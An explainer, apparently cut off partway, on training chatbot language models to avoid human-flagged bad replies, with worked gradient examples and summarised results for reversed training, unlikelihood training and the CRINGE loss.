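# Training dialogue models away from replies that people flagged as bad: unlikelihood, CRINGE and Director

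## Why ordinary training cannot use a bad-reply flag

Most chatbots run on a language model, a neural network that takes the conversation so far and predicts how it continues, one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Developers train the network on large amounts of human writing, and it learns to continue as people would. People are sometimes abusive, dull or wrong, and a model that imitates them closely enough will be too. Users and paid testers can flag a reply as bad, which seems to be exactly the information a developer needs, but the standard training procedure has no way to use the flags.

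At least three methods let a model learn from flagged replies. Unlikelihood training lowers the probability of the flagged word (Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues, 2019, *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*). CRINGE pushes that probability below those of the model's own alternatives (Adolphs, Gao and colleagues, 2022, *The Cringe Loss*). Director adds a second output layer that scores every candidate word (Arora, Shuster and colleagues, 2022, *DIRECTOR*).

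### Ordinary training on one word

Suppose the text so far ends in "You are so", and suppose (to keep the arithmetic small) that only four words can follow. For each word the network outputs a raw score, its logit: 2.30 for "stupid", 1.79 for "right", 1.10 for "funny" and 0 for "seven". A function called softmax turns the logits $s_i$ into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

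The four exponentials come to 10, 6, 3 and 1, which add up to 20. Dividing each by 20 gives "stupid" a probability of 0.50, "right" 0.30, "funny" 0.15 and "seven" 0.05. These figures are invented, and a real vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens, but the calculation is the same.

Suppose the next word in the training text is "right". The cross-entropy loss is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to that word. With $p = 0.30$, the loss is about 1.20; it would be 0 if the model had been certain of "right". Training then moves every logit a little in the direction that lowers the loss. Welleck and colleagues write each move, before the learning rate scales it, as the target minus the prediction, where the target is 1 for the word in the text and 0 for every other word. The logit of "right" is therefore pushed up by 1 − 0.30 = 0.70, and the logit of each other word is pushed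 down by that word's probability: 0.50 for "stupid", 0.15 for "funny" and 0.05 for "seven".

The loss for a whole text is the sum of such terms, one for each token in it. Suppose a person flags "stupid". If the developer adds "You are so stupid" to the training text, training lowers the loss by making "stupid" more likely, which is the opposite of what the person asked for. If the developer leaves the sentence out, the model learns nothing from the complaint.

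Training on good examples does lower bad replies indirectly, since raising "right" lowers "stupid". But the push on "stupid" is −0.50 whether or not anybody objected to it, and in practice the indirect effect seems to be weak. Hamdan and Yuret (2025), in *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, trained Mistral-7B, an open language model, on 6,615 school science questions with their correct answers. Accuracy on other questions from the same test rose from 60% to 66%, but the likelihood of plausible wrong answers did not fall by much. They then trained a second version on wrong answers and scored each option by how much more likely the first version made it than the second did, which raised accuracy to 81%.

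The result is limited because the paired models can only choose between given answers and cannot easily write text. Even wrong answers from an unrelated test raised accuracy to 70%, so part of the gain does not come from learning which particular mistakes to avoid.

### Flags on replies and flags on words

A thumbs-down on "You are so stupid" is a reply-level flag. It applies to the whole reply and doesn't identify the last word as the problem. A token-level flag would mark only "stupid". Training works on tokens, so a method that starts from a reply-level flag has to assign it to individual tokens, usually by copying it to all of them. Adolphs and colleagues, for instance, apply their loss to every token of a flagged reply, including "you" and "are".

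People were flagging individual replies well before the current generation of chatbots. At the 2017 Conversational Intelligence Challenge, a chatbot competition, human judges could vote individual replies up or down, according to *The RLLChatbot* (2018), which describes one entry. Meta's public chatbot BlenderBot 3 had thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Crowdworkers, who are paid to label text online, have produced collections of toxic and self-contradictory replies.

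Flags do not have to come from people. Welleck and colleagues use a rule that gives a word a token-level flag if it belongs to a sequence of words that already appeared in the text. Adolphs and colleagues train a classifier on flagged and unflagged examples, then use it to label replies that the model has just written. This method can produce as many flags as needed, but they include any mistakes the classifier makes.

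### Running the training signal backwards

Ordinary training raises a word's probability, so the obvious way to lower it is to flip the sign of the loss. Training then minimizes $\log p$ on a flagged token instead of $-\log p$, which reverses the push on every logit. If "stupid" is flagged when its probability is 0.50, its logit gets a push of −(1 − 0.50) = −0.50, and the other words' logits get +0.30, +0.15 and +0.05.

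Reversed training becomes a problem once it has made the flagged word unlikely. Suppose the probability of "stupid" has fallen to 0.01 and the other three words share the rest in their old proportions. The push on "stupid" is now −(1 − 0.01) = −0.99, about twice as strong as when the model gave the word half the time. The push in ordinary training also contains the factor 1 − p, but it fades as training raises p toward 1. Reversed training lowers p toward 0, where the push is strongest. The loss also has no minimum at which training would stop. It is −4.6 at a probability of 0.01 and −9.2 at 0.0001, and it falls by another 2.3 each time the probability is divided by ten.

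The effect on the other words is also bad. The table shows one step from that point with a learning rate of 1, which is far larger than anyone would use and was chosen to make the changes visible.

| Word | Probability before | Push on its logit | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| stupid | 0.010 | −0.990 | 0.002 |
| right | 0.594 | +0.594 | 0.677 |
| funny | 0.297 | +0.297 | 0.252 |
| seven | 0.099 | +0.099 | 0.069 |

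"Stupid" could lose only one percentage point. "Right" gained eight, nearly all from "funny" and "seven", which nobody had flagged. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) derives the general form of this "squeezing effect", in which the most likely word gains probability and the rest lose it. The less likely the flagged word already was, the more the rest lose.

*The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (2025) views the proportional rise of the other words more favorably, as a soft way of returning probability to words the model already rated as likely. The average push on a bad word depends heavily on where the bad examples come from. If the model generates them afresh during training, a word with probability 0.01 turns up about once in a hundred tries, and the average push on it is only about 0.01. A stored file of flagged replies applies the full 0.99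 on every pass. Those pushes also affect other predictions, since all predictions share the same network weights. *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs* (2025) finds that unlikely tokens produce the largest gradients and tend to dominate the averaged update.

The clearest practical evidence comes from machine unlearning, which aims to make a model forget part of its training text. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, used the reversed loss to remove the biographies of some invented authors from a model. The model's general usefulness quickly dropped to zero and its answers turned to gibberish. *Crossing the Margin Cliff* (2026) reports a collapse, within tens of training steps, in the model's ability to predict the text it was supposed to keep.

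The natural remedy is to mix in ordinary training on good text, but findings on whether this works differ. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) still gets gibberish, while *Crossing the Margin Cliff* finds that the added term at least gives training a stable point to reach. Unlearning is probably a harsher test than discouraging a few rude replies, so although these failures show that the reversed loss can ruin a model, it won't necessarily ruin a chatbot.

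### Negative training for dialogue

*Negative Training for Neural Dialogue Response Generation* (He and Glass, 2019) had already applied the reversed loss to small dialogue models, with useful results. The paper is interesting mainly for its method of keeping the loss under control.

They first targeted malicious replies. They wrote a list of 500 sentences such as "you are stupid" and "i will kill you". For each sentence, they ran a search for an input that would make the model likely to produce it. If the sentence then counted as a hit, they applied a reversed update, followed by an ordinary update on a real training example, and repeated the pair until the sentence no longer counted as a hit. They used a second list of 500 similar sentences, kept out of training, to test whether the effect carried over.

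| Training conversations | Hits, training list | Hits, unseen list | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ubuntu technical support | 16.4% → 0% | 12.6% → 2% | 59.5 → 60.4 |
| Switchboard phone calls | 27.8% → 3.8% | 27.6% → 13.4% | 42.8 → 42.9 |
| OpenSubtitles film dialogue | 40.7% → 5.8% | 36.6% → 12.2% | 70.8 → 77.9 |

(Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts human text, so lower is better.)

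The loss had no lower bound, but this hardly mattered because of the stopping rule. For the Ubuntu model, a sentence counted as a hit only if each of its words had a probability above roughly 0.017, the model's average on real replies. The updates for an input ended as soon as one word fell below that. Training also needed the ordinary updates, at a tenth of the weight of the reversed ones for Ubuntu and at equal weight for the other two models.

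Even so, frequent words from the list became unlikely in normal sentences. He and Glass therefore exempted "you", "i", "me", "are", "to", "do" and the end-of-sentence marker. When the target is "i hate you", training then lowers the probability of "hate" alone. In effect, they turned a flag on the whole reply into a rough flag on individual tokens by hand.

Their second target was the model that answers everything with "i don't know". On Switchboard, the model's most common reply made up 37.4% of its output. Reversing the updates for any reply that passed a set frequency cut this to 9.8%, close to the 10.0% in the human conversations. The end-of-sentence marker again caused a problem because it occurs in every penalised reply. The model became less likely to stop, and its replies grew long and ungrammatical. Removing the penalty on the marker made replies extremely short, so they used a tenth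 of the normal penalty.

All of this needs a criterion that a program can re-check after each update, such as a list of forbidden sentences or a frequency count, and a file of thumbs-downs doesn't provide one.

### What can go wrong

The rambling replies are an example of fluency loss, in which training on flagged examples lowers the general quality of the model's text. Over-suppression is a narrower problem, in which the text stays fluent but the model avoids harmless words, topics or direct answers because they appeared in flagged replies. He and Glass found that almost every word of their malicious sentences became less likely, especially without the exemptions. They would have preferred to penalize only "take my revenge" in "i shall take my revenge".

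A noisy flag is a wrong one, whether from a slip, carelessness or malice. *The Second Conversational Intelligence Challenge (ConvAI2)* (Dinan, Logacheva and colleagues, 2019) describes how common these can be. The organisers invited volunteers to chat with the competing bots over Facebook Messenger and Telegram and to rate them. They threw away all the volunteers' results because so many of the conversations were senseless or offensive and they had no systematic way to pick out the good ones. Adolphs and colleagues assume in their experiments that nobody flags in bad faith, but note that real users will include some trolls.

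### How researchers measure the damage

Generation F1 compares the model's reply with one that a person gave in the same place. Precision is the share of the model's words that occur in the human reply, recall is the share of the human's words that occur in the model's, and

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

F1 ignores word order and meaning. If the person wrote "i do like dogs" and the model writes "i do not like dogs", precision is 4/5, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.89. A good reply in different words may score near zero. Dinan et al. found that answering every message with "i am you to do and your is like" scored 19.6 (out of 100) on the competition's test set, higher than any entrant. Arora et al. and Adolphs et al. use F1 on the same dataset to check that their models can still hold a normal conversation, and every score in their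 main comparisons on toxicity and contradiction is lower than the nonsense sentence's. A clear drop in F1 is still a warning, but a steady F1 is weak evidence that the text is still good.

Perplexity is $e$ raised to the average cross-entropy loss on human text. A value of 20 means the model is, on average, as unsure as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. The weakness of this test is that the model never writes anything. The ordinary model that Welleck and colleagues started from had a perplexity of 25.6, close to the best of its day, but 44% of the four-word sequences in its continuations were repeats, compared with 0.6% in human text.

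Classifier accuracy is the share of a chatbot's replies that a trained classifier labels acceptable, so despite its name it measures the chatbot's performance. A chatbot that answers every insult with the same polite formula can score very well, which is why these papers also report F1. The classifier's errors also affect the score. This risk is greater when the same classifier labels the training replies and scores the final ones, as in the toxicity experiments of Adolphs and colleagues, who rechecked those results with a separate toxicity-scoring service.

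Human judgement comes closest to measuring what a developer cares about, but it is expensive and the samples are small. He and Glass had four people compare 300 samples per dataset. On Switchboard, the raters preferred the retrained model 36% of the time and the original 18%, and called the rest ties. They judged one reply at a time, so their ratings would not have penalized a bot for giving the same pleasant answer every time. Human ratings of whole conversations can also rank models differently from automatic scores. At ConvAI2, the Hugging Face team led on every automatic measure, but another team won the human evaluation.

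All four measures can miss over-suppression. F1 and perplexity average over thousands of words, so they barely change when a few harmless ones go missing. A toxicity classifier doesn't penalize the loss of harmless words, and a rater who sees one reply cannot tell what the model has stopped saying. He and Glass detected over-suppression by comparing word probabilities before and after training.

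## Unlikelihood: lowering the probability of the flagged word

Reversed training pushes hardest on words that are already unlikely. The unlikelihood loss of Welleck and colleagues pushes hardest on words that are still likely. If the model gives the flagged word a probability of $p$, the loss is

$$L = -\log(1 - p)$$

The unlikelihood loss is −log(1 − p), where p is the probability the model gives the flagged word. Since 1 − p is the probability of any other word, this is the ordinary cross-entropy loss for the answer "not that word". It is 2.30 when p is 0.90, 0.69 when p is 0.50 and 0.01 when p is 0.01. Its minimum is 0, when p is 0, whereas the reversed loss, log p, has no minimum. Developers multiply the unlikelihood loss by a weight, alpha, and add it to the cross-entropy loss on good text.

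### One step of training

The push on each logit follows from how p responds to the logits. Under softmax, a small rise in the flagged word's own logit raises p at a rate of p(1 − p), and a small rise in the logit of another word i lowers p at a rate of p·p_i. The loss grows with p at a rate of 1/(1 − p). Multiplying these rates, and reversing the sign because training moves downhill, gives

$$\Delta s_{\text{flagged}} = -p, \qquad \Delta s_i = +\frac{p\,p_i}{1-p}$$

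If the flagged word "stupid" has a probability of 0.50, one step with a learning rate of 1 lowers its logit by 0.50 and raises the logits of "right", "funny" and "seven" by 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05. The probability of "stupid" falls from 0.50 to 0.32, while "right" rises from 0.30 to 0.43, "funny" from 0.15 to 0.19 and "seven" from 0.050 to 0.056. The most likely alternative gains the most, but even "seven" gains, although it makes no sense after "You are so".

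Reversed training gave the same four pushes, but only because p was 0.50. In general, each unlikelihood push is the reversed push multiplied by p/(1 − p), the odds of the flagged word.

| Probability of the flagged word | Push on it, reversed training | Push on it, unlikelihood |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | −0.10 | −0.90 |
| 0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| 0.10 | −0.90 | −0.10 |
| 0.01 | −0.99 | −0.01 |

The multiplier is the same for every word, so the two losses move the logits in the same direction and differ only in the size of the step. The squeezing effect therefore remains, but it becomes very small as p falls. When p is 0.01, one unlikelihood step raises the probability of "right" from 0.594 to 0.595, while a reversed step raises it to 0.677.

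Unlikelihood lowers a flagged word's probability more slowly as that probability nears zero, so it works without the stopping rule that He and Glass needed and can use a fixed file of flagged replies. This slowing also means that a chatbot that picks words at random according to their probabilities will still produce the flagged word now and then.

### Harmless words in a flagged reply

A reply-level flag on "You are so stupid" also penalizes "are", which is harmless and easy to predict. If the model gives "are" a probability of 0.90 after "You", unlikelihood pushes its logit by −0.90, but pushes the logit of "stupid" by only −0.50. Reversed training would have pushed "are" by just −0.10. Because unlikelihood's push equals the word's probability, it fades once a bad word has become rare, which protects the model, but it is strongest on ordinary grammar.

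Training on good replies has to counteract this. Suppose that "are" follows "You" in 90% of good replies, that alpha is 1, and that training uses one flagged reply for every good one. The average push on "are" is 0.90 − p from the good replies and −p from the flagged ones, where p is the model's probability for "are", so the two cancel at p = 0.45. With ten good replies for every flagged one, they cancel at 0.82. If "stupid" never follows "You are so" in the good replies, they never push its probability back up.

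This calculation treats every "You" as the same context. A real network's predictions also depend on the rest of the conversation, so training can partly confine the damage to contexts like those of the flagged replies. A chatbot that always picks the most likely word may still choose "are" at a probability of 0.45. But the calculation shows why the amount of good text matters and why a larger alpha causes more over-suppression.

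### When the correct word is also known

Welleck and colleagues' gradient formula covers a different case, in which the same position has a correct word to raise and a flagged word to lower. Suppose the text continues with "right" and a rule flags "stupid" as a bad alternative. With alpha at 1, the pushes add up as follows.

| Word | Cross-entropy | Unlikelihood | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| right (correct) | +0.70 | +0.30 | +1.00 |
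| stupid (flagged) | −0.50 | −0.50 | −1.00 |
| funny | −0.15 | +0.15 | 0 |
| seven | −0.05 | +0.05 | 0 |

For any alpha, which the formulas write as α, the total push on the flagged word is −p(1 + α), and the total push on a word that is neither correct nor flagged is

$$-p_i\left(1 - \alpha\,\frac{p}{1-p}\right)$$

Such bystanders rise only if p is above 1/(1 + α), which is 0.50 when α is 1 and 0.09 when α is 10. A flagged reply has no correct word at the same position, so the cross-entropy column does not apply and the bystanders always get an upward push. Cross-entropy applies to the good replies, which are in other conversations.

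Even when the correct word is known, a very large alpha can lower its probability. In *Multi-level Adaptive Contrastive Learning for Knowledge Internalization in Dialogue Generation*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2023) repeat this concern from earlier work. The probability can fall even though the formula always pushes the correct word's logit up, because another likely word can get a much bigger push. For example, alpha could be 100, with probabilities of 0.05 for the flagged word "stupid", 0.10 for the correct word "right", 0.80 for "funny" and 0.05 for "seven". The logit of "right" then gets a push of +1.43 and that of "funny" gets +3.41, so the probability of "right" falls.

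### Tests with a repetition rule

Welleck and colleagues built the loss to stop language models from repeating themselves, and they used only a rule to flag words. They trained a 16-layer network on Wikipedia articles and had it continue passages from articles it had not seen. Even in single-word predictions, the model tended to repeat recent words. Its top choice had appeared in the previous 128 words 62% of the time, compared with 49% for the real next word.

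The loss has two forms. The token-level form trains on real articles. At each position, it flags every word that has already appeared in the passage, except the one that comes next. This rule is crude, since it penalizes "the" almost everywhere, but it needs no human labeling, and the article always provides the correct next word.

The sequence-level form trains the model on its own writing. The model reads 50 words of an article and writes 100 more, and the rule flags each word that belongs to a four-word sequence already used. Training lasts only 1,500 updates, about half on these flags and the rest on ordinary text. This form is much closer to learning from flagged replies, because the bad text comes from the model and no correct word is available.

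The table gives the results on the test articles. Greedy decoding always picks the most likely next word, while beam search keeps several partial continuations and returns the one with the highest overall probability.

| Training | Repeats, greedy | Repeats, beam search | Distinct words, greedy | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 44.2% | 52.3% | 10,800 | 25.6 |
| Token-level | 28.3% | 33.6% | 13,200 | 26.9 |
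| Sequence-level | 13.7% | 1.9% | 13,100 | 25.4 |
| Both | 5.8% | 1.3% | 15,400 | 26.7 |
| Human text | 0.6% | 0.6% | 19,800 | – |

The sequence-level form reduced repetition far more than the token-level form did, and it didn't raise perplexity. The small rise in perplexity came from the token-level form, which flags many acceptable words.

Human raters mostly agreed. Crowdworkers compared two continuations and chose the more natural one. They preferred the model with both kinds of training to the ordinary model 41 times to 9, and the sequence-level model to the ordinary one 41 times to 17. The token-level model's lead of 17 to 13 could easily be chance. These margins may be somewhat inflated, because workers had to pass two test questions by choosing real text over the ordinary model's. This removed the 61% who failed at least one question and left workers who had already rejected the ordinary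 model's writing twice.

Two fixes that need no retraining are harder to beat. Nucleus sampling draws the next word at random from the most likely candidates, and beam blocking forbids any repeated four-word sequence. Crowdworkers preferred the best unlikelihood model to nucleus sampling by 47 to 33 and to beam blocking by 50 to 34, but neither difference is statistically significant. Language researchers preferred it by 30 to 6 and 25 to 9 respectively, and both differences are significant. Crowdworkers still preferred human text to the model's, 46 to 26.

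The loss also worked on GPT-2, which OpenAI had already trained on web text. Sequence-level training cut its repeats from 50.6% to 4.2%. Perplexity also fell, from 20.8 to 18.5, so Welleck and colleagues describe the model's language quality as maintained. But any further training on Wikipedia makes GPT-2 better at predicting Wikipedia, and ordinary training lowered perplexity to 15.8, about twice the improvement that unlikelihood achieved.

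That drawback may come from the details of the training run. *Implicit Unlikelihood Training* (Lagutin, Gavrilov and Kalaidin, 2021) repeated the sequence-level method on GPT-2 with five runs per setting. Repetition under greedy decoding averaged 5.6% for the small model, with a standard deviation of 3.3 points between runs, and 2.4% for the medium one. The medium model's perplexity was 13.3, slightly better than the 13.8 from ordinary training. Adding reinforcement learning, with a reward for text that did not repeat itself, reduced the small model's repetition to below 1% at about the same perplexity.

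### Random flags

In an appendix, Welleck and colleagues describe an experiment more directly relevant to human feedback, in which they flagged the model's words at random instead of flagging repeated words. With 10% of the words flagged, repetition under greedy decoding fell from 42.9% to 25.3% on a separate set of unseen articles, and perplexity did not get worse. Flagging repeated words brought repetition down to 13.0%, so random flagging achieved more than half of that improvement without any information about which words were at fault.

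The gradient probably explains this. A model stuck in a loop gives the next word of the loop a very high probability, and the push against a flagged word is proportional to that probability. Random flags therefore affect loops most. This helps when flags are noisy, but only with faults in which the model is overconfident. It would not help with an insult to which the model gives a probability of 0.05.

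Flagging 90% of the words at random is close to copying a reply-level flag to every token. With greedy decoding, repetition was 43.4%, no better than before, and the number of distinct words in the continuations fell by half, from 10,600 to 5,300. With beam search, repetition fell from 49.5% to 23.1%. Welleck and colleagues don't explain the difference. The comparison with real feedback is imperfect because every continuation here gets flags, whereas people flag only some replies.

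### Copying and repetition in dialogue

Li, Roller and colleagues (2019), in *Don't Say That! Making Inconsistent Dialogue Unlikely with Unlikelihood Training*, brought the loss to chatbots. In most of their experiments a program did the flagging, but they also applied the loss to contradictions that people had labelled. They started with a model trained on about 2.2 billion Reddit comments and trained it further on ConvAI2 (casual conversations between people with assigned personas), Wizard of Wikipedia (conversations in which one speaker can draw on an encyclopedia passage) and ELI5 (long answers to questions).

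Two rules flagged words in replies that the model had just written. One flagged any word in a sequence that the model had copied from the conversation or the passage. The other flagged any word in a sequence that it had already used in the same reply.

| Dataset | Flags used | Copied | Repeated | F1 | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvAI2 | none | 11.3% | 2.1% | 19.9 | 11.4 |
| | copying | 3.3% | 0.7% | 19.4 | 11.8 |
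| | repetition | 9.8% | 0.05% | 20.3 | 11.4 |
| | both | 3.5% | 0.2% | 19.3 | 11.9 |
| Wizard of Wikipedia | none | 44.1% | 1.4% | 36.8 | 8.3 |
| | copying | 22.9% | 3.7% | 34.6 | 8.8 |
| | repetition | 42.6% | 0.1% | 37.1 | 8.3 |
| | both | 31.3% | 0.9% | 35.8 | 8.5 |
| ELI5 | none | 3.3% | 61.7% | 13.0 | 21.0 |
| | copying | 0.8% | 32.2% | 16.3 | 21.4 |
| | repetition | 1.5% | 5.5% | 18.3 | 21.4 |
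| | both | 0.9% | 7.8% | 18.4 | 21.8 |

(People copied 2.2%, 16.0% and 0.9% on the three datasets and repeated 0.04%, 0.1% and 1.0%.)

Each rule reduced the fault it targeted on every dataset and raised perplexity only slightly. The gain was clearest on ELI5, where the ordinary model repeated itself for most of each answer. Removing the repetition raised F1 by more than five points, and across 150 comparisons human raters significantly preferred the new answers.

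On Wizard of Wikipedia, however, penalizing copying raised repetition within replies from 1.4% to 3.7%. When training lowers the probability of a copied word, most of that probability moves to words the model already rated as likely, which may include words it has just used. With beam search, repetition stayed low, but the model trained only against repetition copied more than the ordinary model, 64.5% against 58.2%. Reducing one fault can evidently increase another, and developers would need to measure both to notice.

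The copying rule also lowered F1 on this dataset by about two points. This drop is hard to interpret because the human replies draw on the same passage, so a model can raise its F1 by copying it. A chatbot that answers from a passage needs many of the passage's words, so flagging all of them is too broad. Yang and colleagues therefore flag only one passage word at each position, the one the model currently rates most likely, and only when it isn't the correct next word. They also multiply the loss by a factor that falls from 2 to 0 as the word's probability falls from 1 to 0, which makes the push fade even faster. The copying problem had persisted beyond the small models of 2019. After ordinary training on Wizard of Wikipedia, the longest sequence of words that LLaMA-7B's replies shared with the passage, in the same order but with gaps allowed, made up 44% of the reply on average, compared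 with 24% for people.

### Overused words

Li and colleagues' last rule-based test dealt with dullness. Chatbots lean on common words, so the rule compared how often the model had recently used each word with how often people use it, and penalized the overused ones. The size of the penalty for a word was

$$\beta = p_{\text{model}} \log\frac{p_{\text{model}}}{p_{\text{human}}}$$

where the probabilities here are overall shares of all words written. If a word makes up 5% of the model's output and 4% of human text, β is about 0.011. This is why the values of alpha in the table can be so large: a weight of 1,000 amounts to about 11 for such a word.

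The four groups of words, from most to least frequent, account for 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the words people use on ConvAI2.

| Model | Frequent | Medium | Rare | Rarest | F1 | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human text | 40.0% | 30.0% | 20.0% | 10.0% | – | – |
| Ordinary | 49.1% | 28.2% | 15.7% | 6.8% | 19.9 | 11.4 |
| alpha = 1 | 48.3% | 28.9% | 16.3% | 6.3% | 20.0 | 11.4 |
| alpha = 10 | 45.9% | 32.8% | 15.4% | 5.8% | 20.1 | 11.9 |
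| alpha = 100 | 43.0% | 33.5% | 16.3% | 7.1% | 19.0 | 12.5 |
| alpha = 1,000 | 39.9% | 33.9% | 18.8% | 7.3% | 17.4 | 14.4 |

At an alpha of 10, the share of frequent words fell by about three points, the share of medium words rose by more than that, and the shares of both groups of rare words fell. This is expected from the gradient, since the most likely alternatives to a very common word tend to be fairly common words. Frequent words fell to the human level only at an alpha of 1,000, and even then the model overused medium words and underused the rarest.

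By that point the model was clearly less fluent, with perplexity up by a quarter and F1 down by 2.5 points. Raters chose which chatbot they would rather talk to for a long time, in about 200 comparisons for each pair of models. They significantly preferred the models with an alpha of 10 or 100 to the ordinary one, but not those with an alpha of 1 or 1,000, so the model whose word frequencies were closest to human use was not one they significantly preferred. Nucleus sampling can also shift word frequencies without extra training, but at settings that gave frequencies similar to those of the model with an alpha of 100, its F1 was 16.0, compared with 19.0 for that model.

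### Does the loss promote the wrong words?

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) criticize unlikelihood in *A Simple Contrastive Learning Objective for Alleviating Neural Text Degeneration*. Their gradient analysis finds that unlikelihood raises the probability of irrelevant words and, when a position has several flagged words, may even raise the probability of one of them.

The claim about several flagged words is correct. Each flagged word gets its own downward push, but it also gets an upward push as a bystander to all the others. The total for flagged word c is

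$$-p_c\left(1 - \sum_{c' \neq c} \frac{p_{c'}}{1 - p_{c'}}\right)$$

where the sum runs over the other flagged words. Suppose "stupid" is at 0.60 and "funny" at 0.15, with flags on both. The odds of "stupid" are 1.5, so the logit of "funny" gets −0.15 × (1 − 1.5), or about +0.08. Jiang and colleagues leave the cross-entropy loss out of this calculation. Adding it, with alpha at 1, means that "funny" rises only if the odds of the other flagged words total more than 2, which for a single word means a probability above two thirds. The effect also tends to end by itself, because "stupid" is falling, and once its odds are low enough the push on "funny" turns negative.

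This can happen in Welleck and colleagues' token-level training, which flags nearly every earlier word at once, but not when a reply is flagged, because a reply has only one word at each position.

For flagged replies, the serious objection is the one about irrelevant words. "Seven" does get a push of +0.05. In token-level training, the cross-entropy loss on the correct word cancels such pushes unless the flagged word is very likely, but a flagged reply has no correct word to train on. Some of the rise is unavoidable, since probabilities add up to 1 and other words must gain whatever "stupid" loses. The loss doesn't specify which words should gain, so their shares depend on the probabilities the model already gives them.

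Jiang and colleagues proposed an alternative that raises the correct word's logit, lowers the flagged word's by the same amount, and leaves every other logit alone. With "right" as the correct word, the pushes in the example would be +0.625 and −0.625. They compared this method with unlikelihood on the smallest GPT-2, using Wikipedia text and greedy decoding.

| Training | Repeats | Perplexity, 512 tokens | Perplexity, 50 tokens |
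|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 50.9% | 18.0 | 26.0 |
| Unlikelihood, token-level | 33.9% | 18.9 | 26.6 |
| Unlikelihood, both levels | 14.4% | 18.9 | 27.4 |
| Jiang and colleagues' loss | 0.8% | 18.7 | 64.0 |

The difference in repetition is large, but it probably overstates the weakness of unlikelihood. Jiang and colleagues had to train the version with both levels at a tenth of the learning rate they used elsewhere, and Lagutin and colleagues reduced repetition to 5.6% with a model of the same size. The new loss also more than doubled perplexity on short texts. Jiang and colleagues attribute the general rise in perplexity on short texts to the training texts being a different length, and they judge from examples that the writing did not get worse.

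Human raters preferred the new loss in 48% of comparisons and unlikelihood in 43%, which was not a significant difference. The comparisons excluded highly repetitive text, a failure that was more common with unlikelihood.

The reason for the low learning rate is perhaps the best evidence for the objection. At the normal rate, unlikelihood produced strings such as "blind blind blind" and "chin chin chin" in the middle of encyclopedia prose. Even at the low rate, Jiang and colleagues found that late in a continuation the model's top choice was only slightly more probable than the alternatives. Sequence-level training flags words that the model has just chosen as most likely, so each round lowers the probability of the top word and raises the probability of all the others. After enough rounds, there may be no clear top choice, and the model can pick a nonsensical word. If the training data included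 a correct word at each position, the lost probability could go to that word, but a thumbs-down doesn't supply one.

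## CRINGE: pushing the flagged word below the model's own alternatives

A flagged reply doesn't come with the correct word, so Adolphs and colleagues use one of the model's own predictions instead. Their CRINGE loss (ContRastive Iterative Negative GEneration) compares the flagged word with another word that the model rates as likely in the same place, and training lowers the flagged word's logit relative to the other word's. As with unlikelihood, training minimizes the ordinary cross-entropy loss on good replies plus alpha times the new loss on flagged replies.

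### One step of training

For each token of a flagged reply, the procedure has four steps.

1. Run the model on the conversation and on the part of the reply before the token. This gives a logit for every word in the vocabulary.
2. Take the k words with the highest logits, leaving out the flagged one.
3. Turn those k logits into probabilities with softmax and draw one word at random. This word is the alternative.
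4. Compute the loss

$$L = \log\left(1 + e^{\,s_{\text{flagged}} - s_{\text{alternative}}}\right)$$

This is the cross-entropy loss for a choice between only two words, with the alternative as the right answer. It is 0.69 when the two logits are equal, and it approaches 0 as the flagged word drops further below the alternative. The flagged logit goes down and the alternative's logit goes up by the same amount,

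$$\frac{p_{\text{flagged}}}{p_{\text{flagged}} + p_{\text{alternative}}}$$

and no other logit gets a push.

In the running example, "stupid" has a probability of 0.50, "right" 0.30, "funny" 0.15 and "seven" 0.05. With k = 2, the candidates are "right" and "funny". Softmax over these two gives "right" a chance of 2/3 and "funny" a chance of 1/3.

| Alternative drawn | Chance | stupid | right | funny | seven |
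|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | 2/3 | −0.63 | +0.63 | 0 | 0 |
| funny | 1/3 | −0.77 | 0 | +0.77 | 0 |
| Average | – | −0.67 | +0.42 | +0.26 | 0 |

One average step with a learning rate of 1 lowers the probability of "stupid" from 0.50 to 0.27 and raises "right" from 0.30 to 0.48 and "funny" from 0.15 to 0.20. "Seven" also rises slightly, from 0.050 to 0.052, because the updates to "right" and "funny" don't take up all the probability that "stupid" loses. The program draws a new alternative each time it reaches the example, so over many passes the updates come close to the average.

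The choice of k matters more than you would expect from the formula. With k = 3, "seven" joins the candidates. It comes up only one time in ten, but it then gets a push of +0.91, so its average push is +0.09, compared with +0.05 from unlikelihood. The short list of candidates therefore keeps nonsense words from gaining, which the comparison between two words would not do alone. Adolphs and colleagues use k = 5 throughout, with a vocabulary of many thousands of tokens.

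### The same formula as unlikelihood

CRINGE and unlikelihood look different on paper, but they are closely related. The probability of any word other than the flagged one, 1 − p, is the sum of the other words' exponentials divided by the sum of all the exponentials. Putting that into the unlikelihood loss gives

$$-\log(1-p) = \log\left(1 + e^{\,s_{\text{flagged}} - S}\right), \qquad S = \log \sum_{j \neq \text{flagged}} e^{s_j}$$

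The unlikelihood loss is the CRINGE formula with the alternative's logit replaced by S, the log-sum-exp of all the other logits, which acts as a single logit for the other words combined. In the example, S is log(6 + 3 + 1) = 2.30, which equals the logit of "stupid", so the unlikelihood loss is 0.69. The CRINGE loss is 0.98 if the alternative is "right" and 1.47 if it is "funny".

If the vocabulary had only two words, the pool would contain one word and the two losses would be identical. With more words, unlikelihood divides the upward push among all the words in the pool in proportion to their probabilities, while CRINGE gives it all to one of the top k. A single word's logit is lower than the logit of a pool containing it, so CRINGE always pushes the flagged word down at least as hard as unlikelihood does.

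### How hard each loss pushes

The table compares how hard the two losses push down the flagged word. The difference can be small or very large, depending on how likely the alternative is. The last column gives the push from a third loss, used in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*. That loss minimizes the bad token's probability p without taking a logarithm, so its push is p(1 − p).

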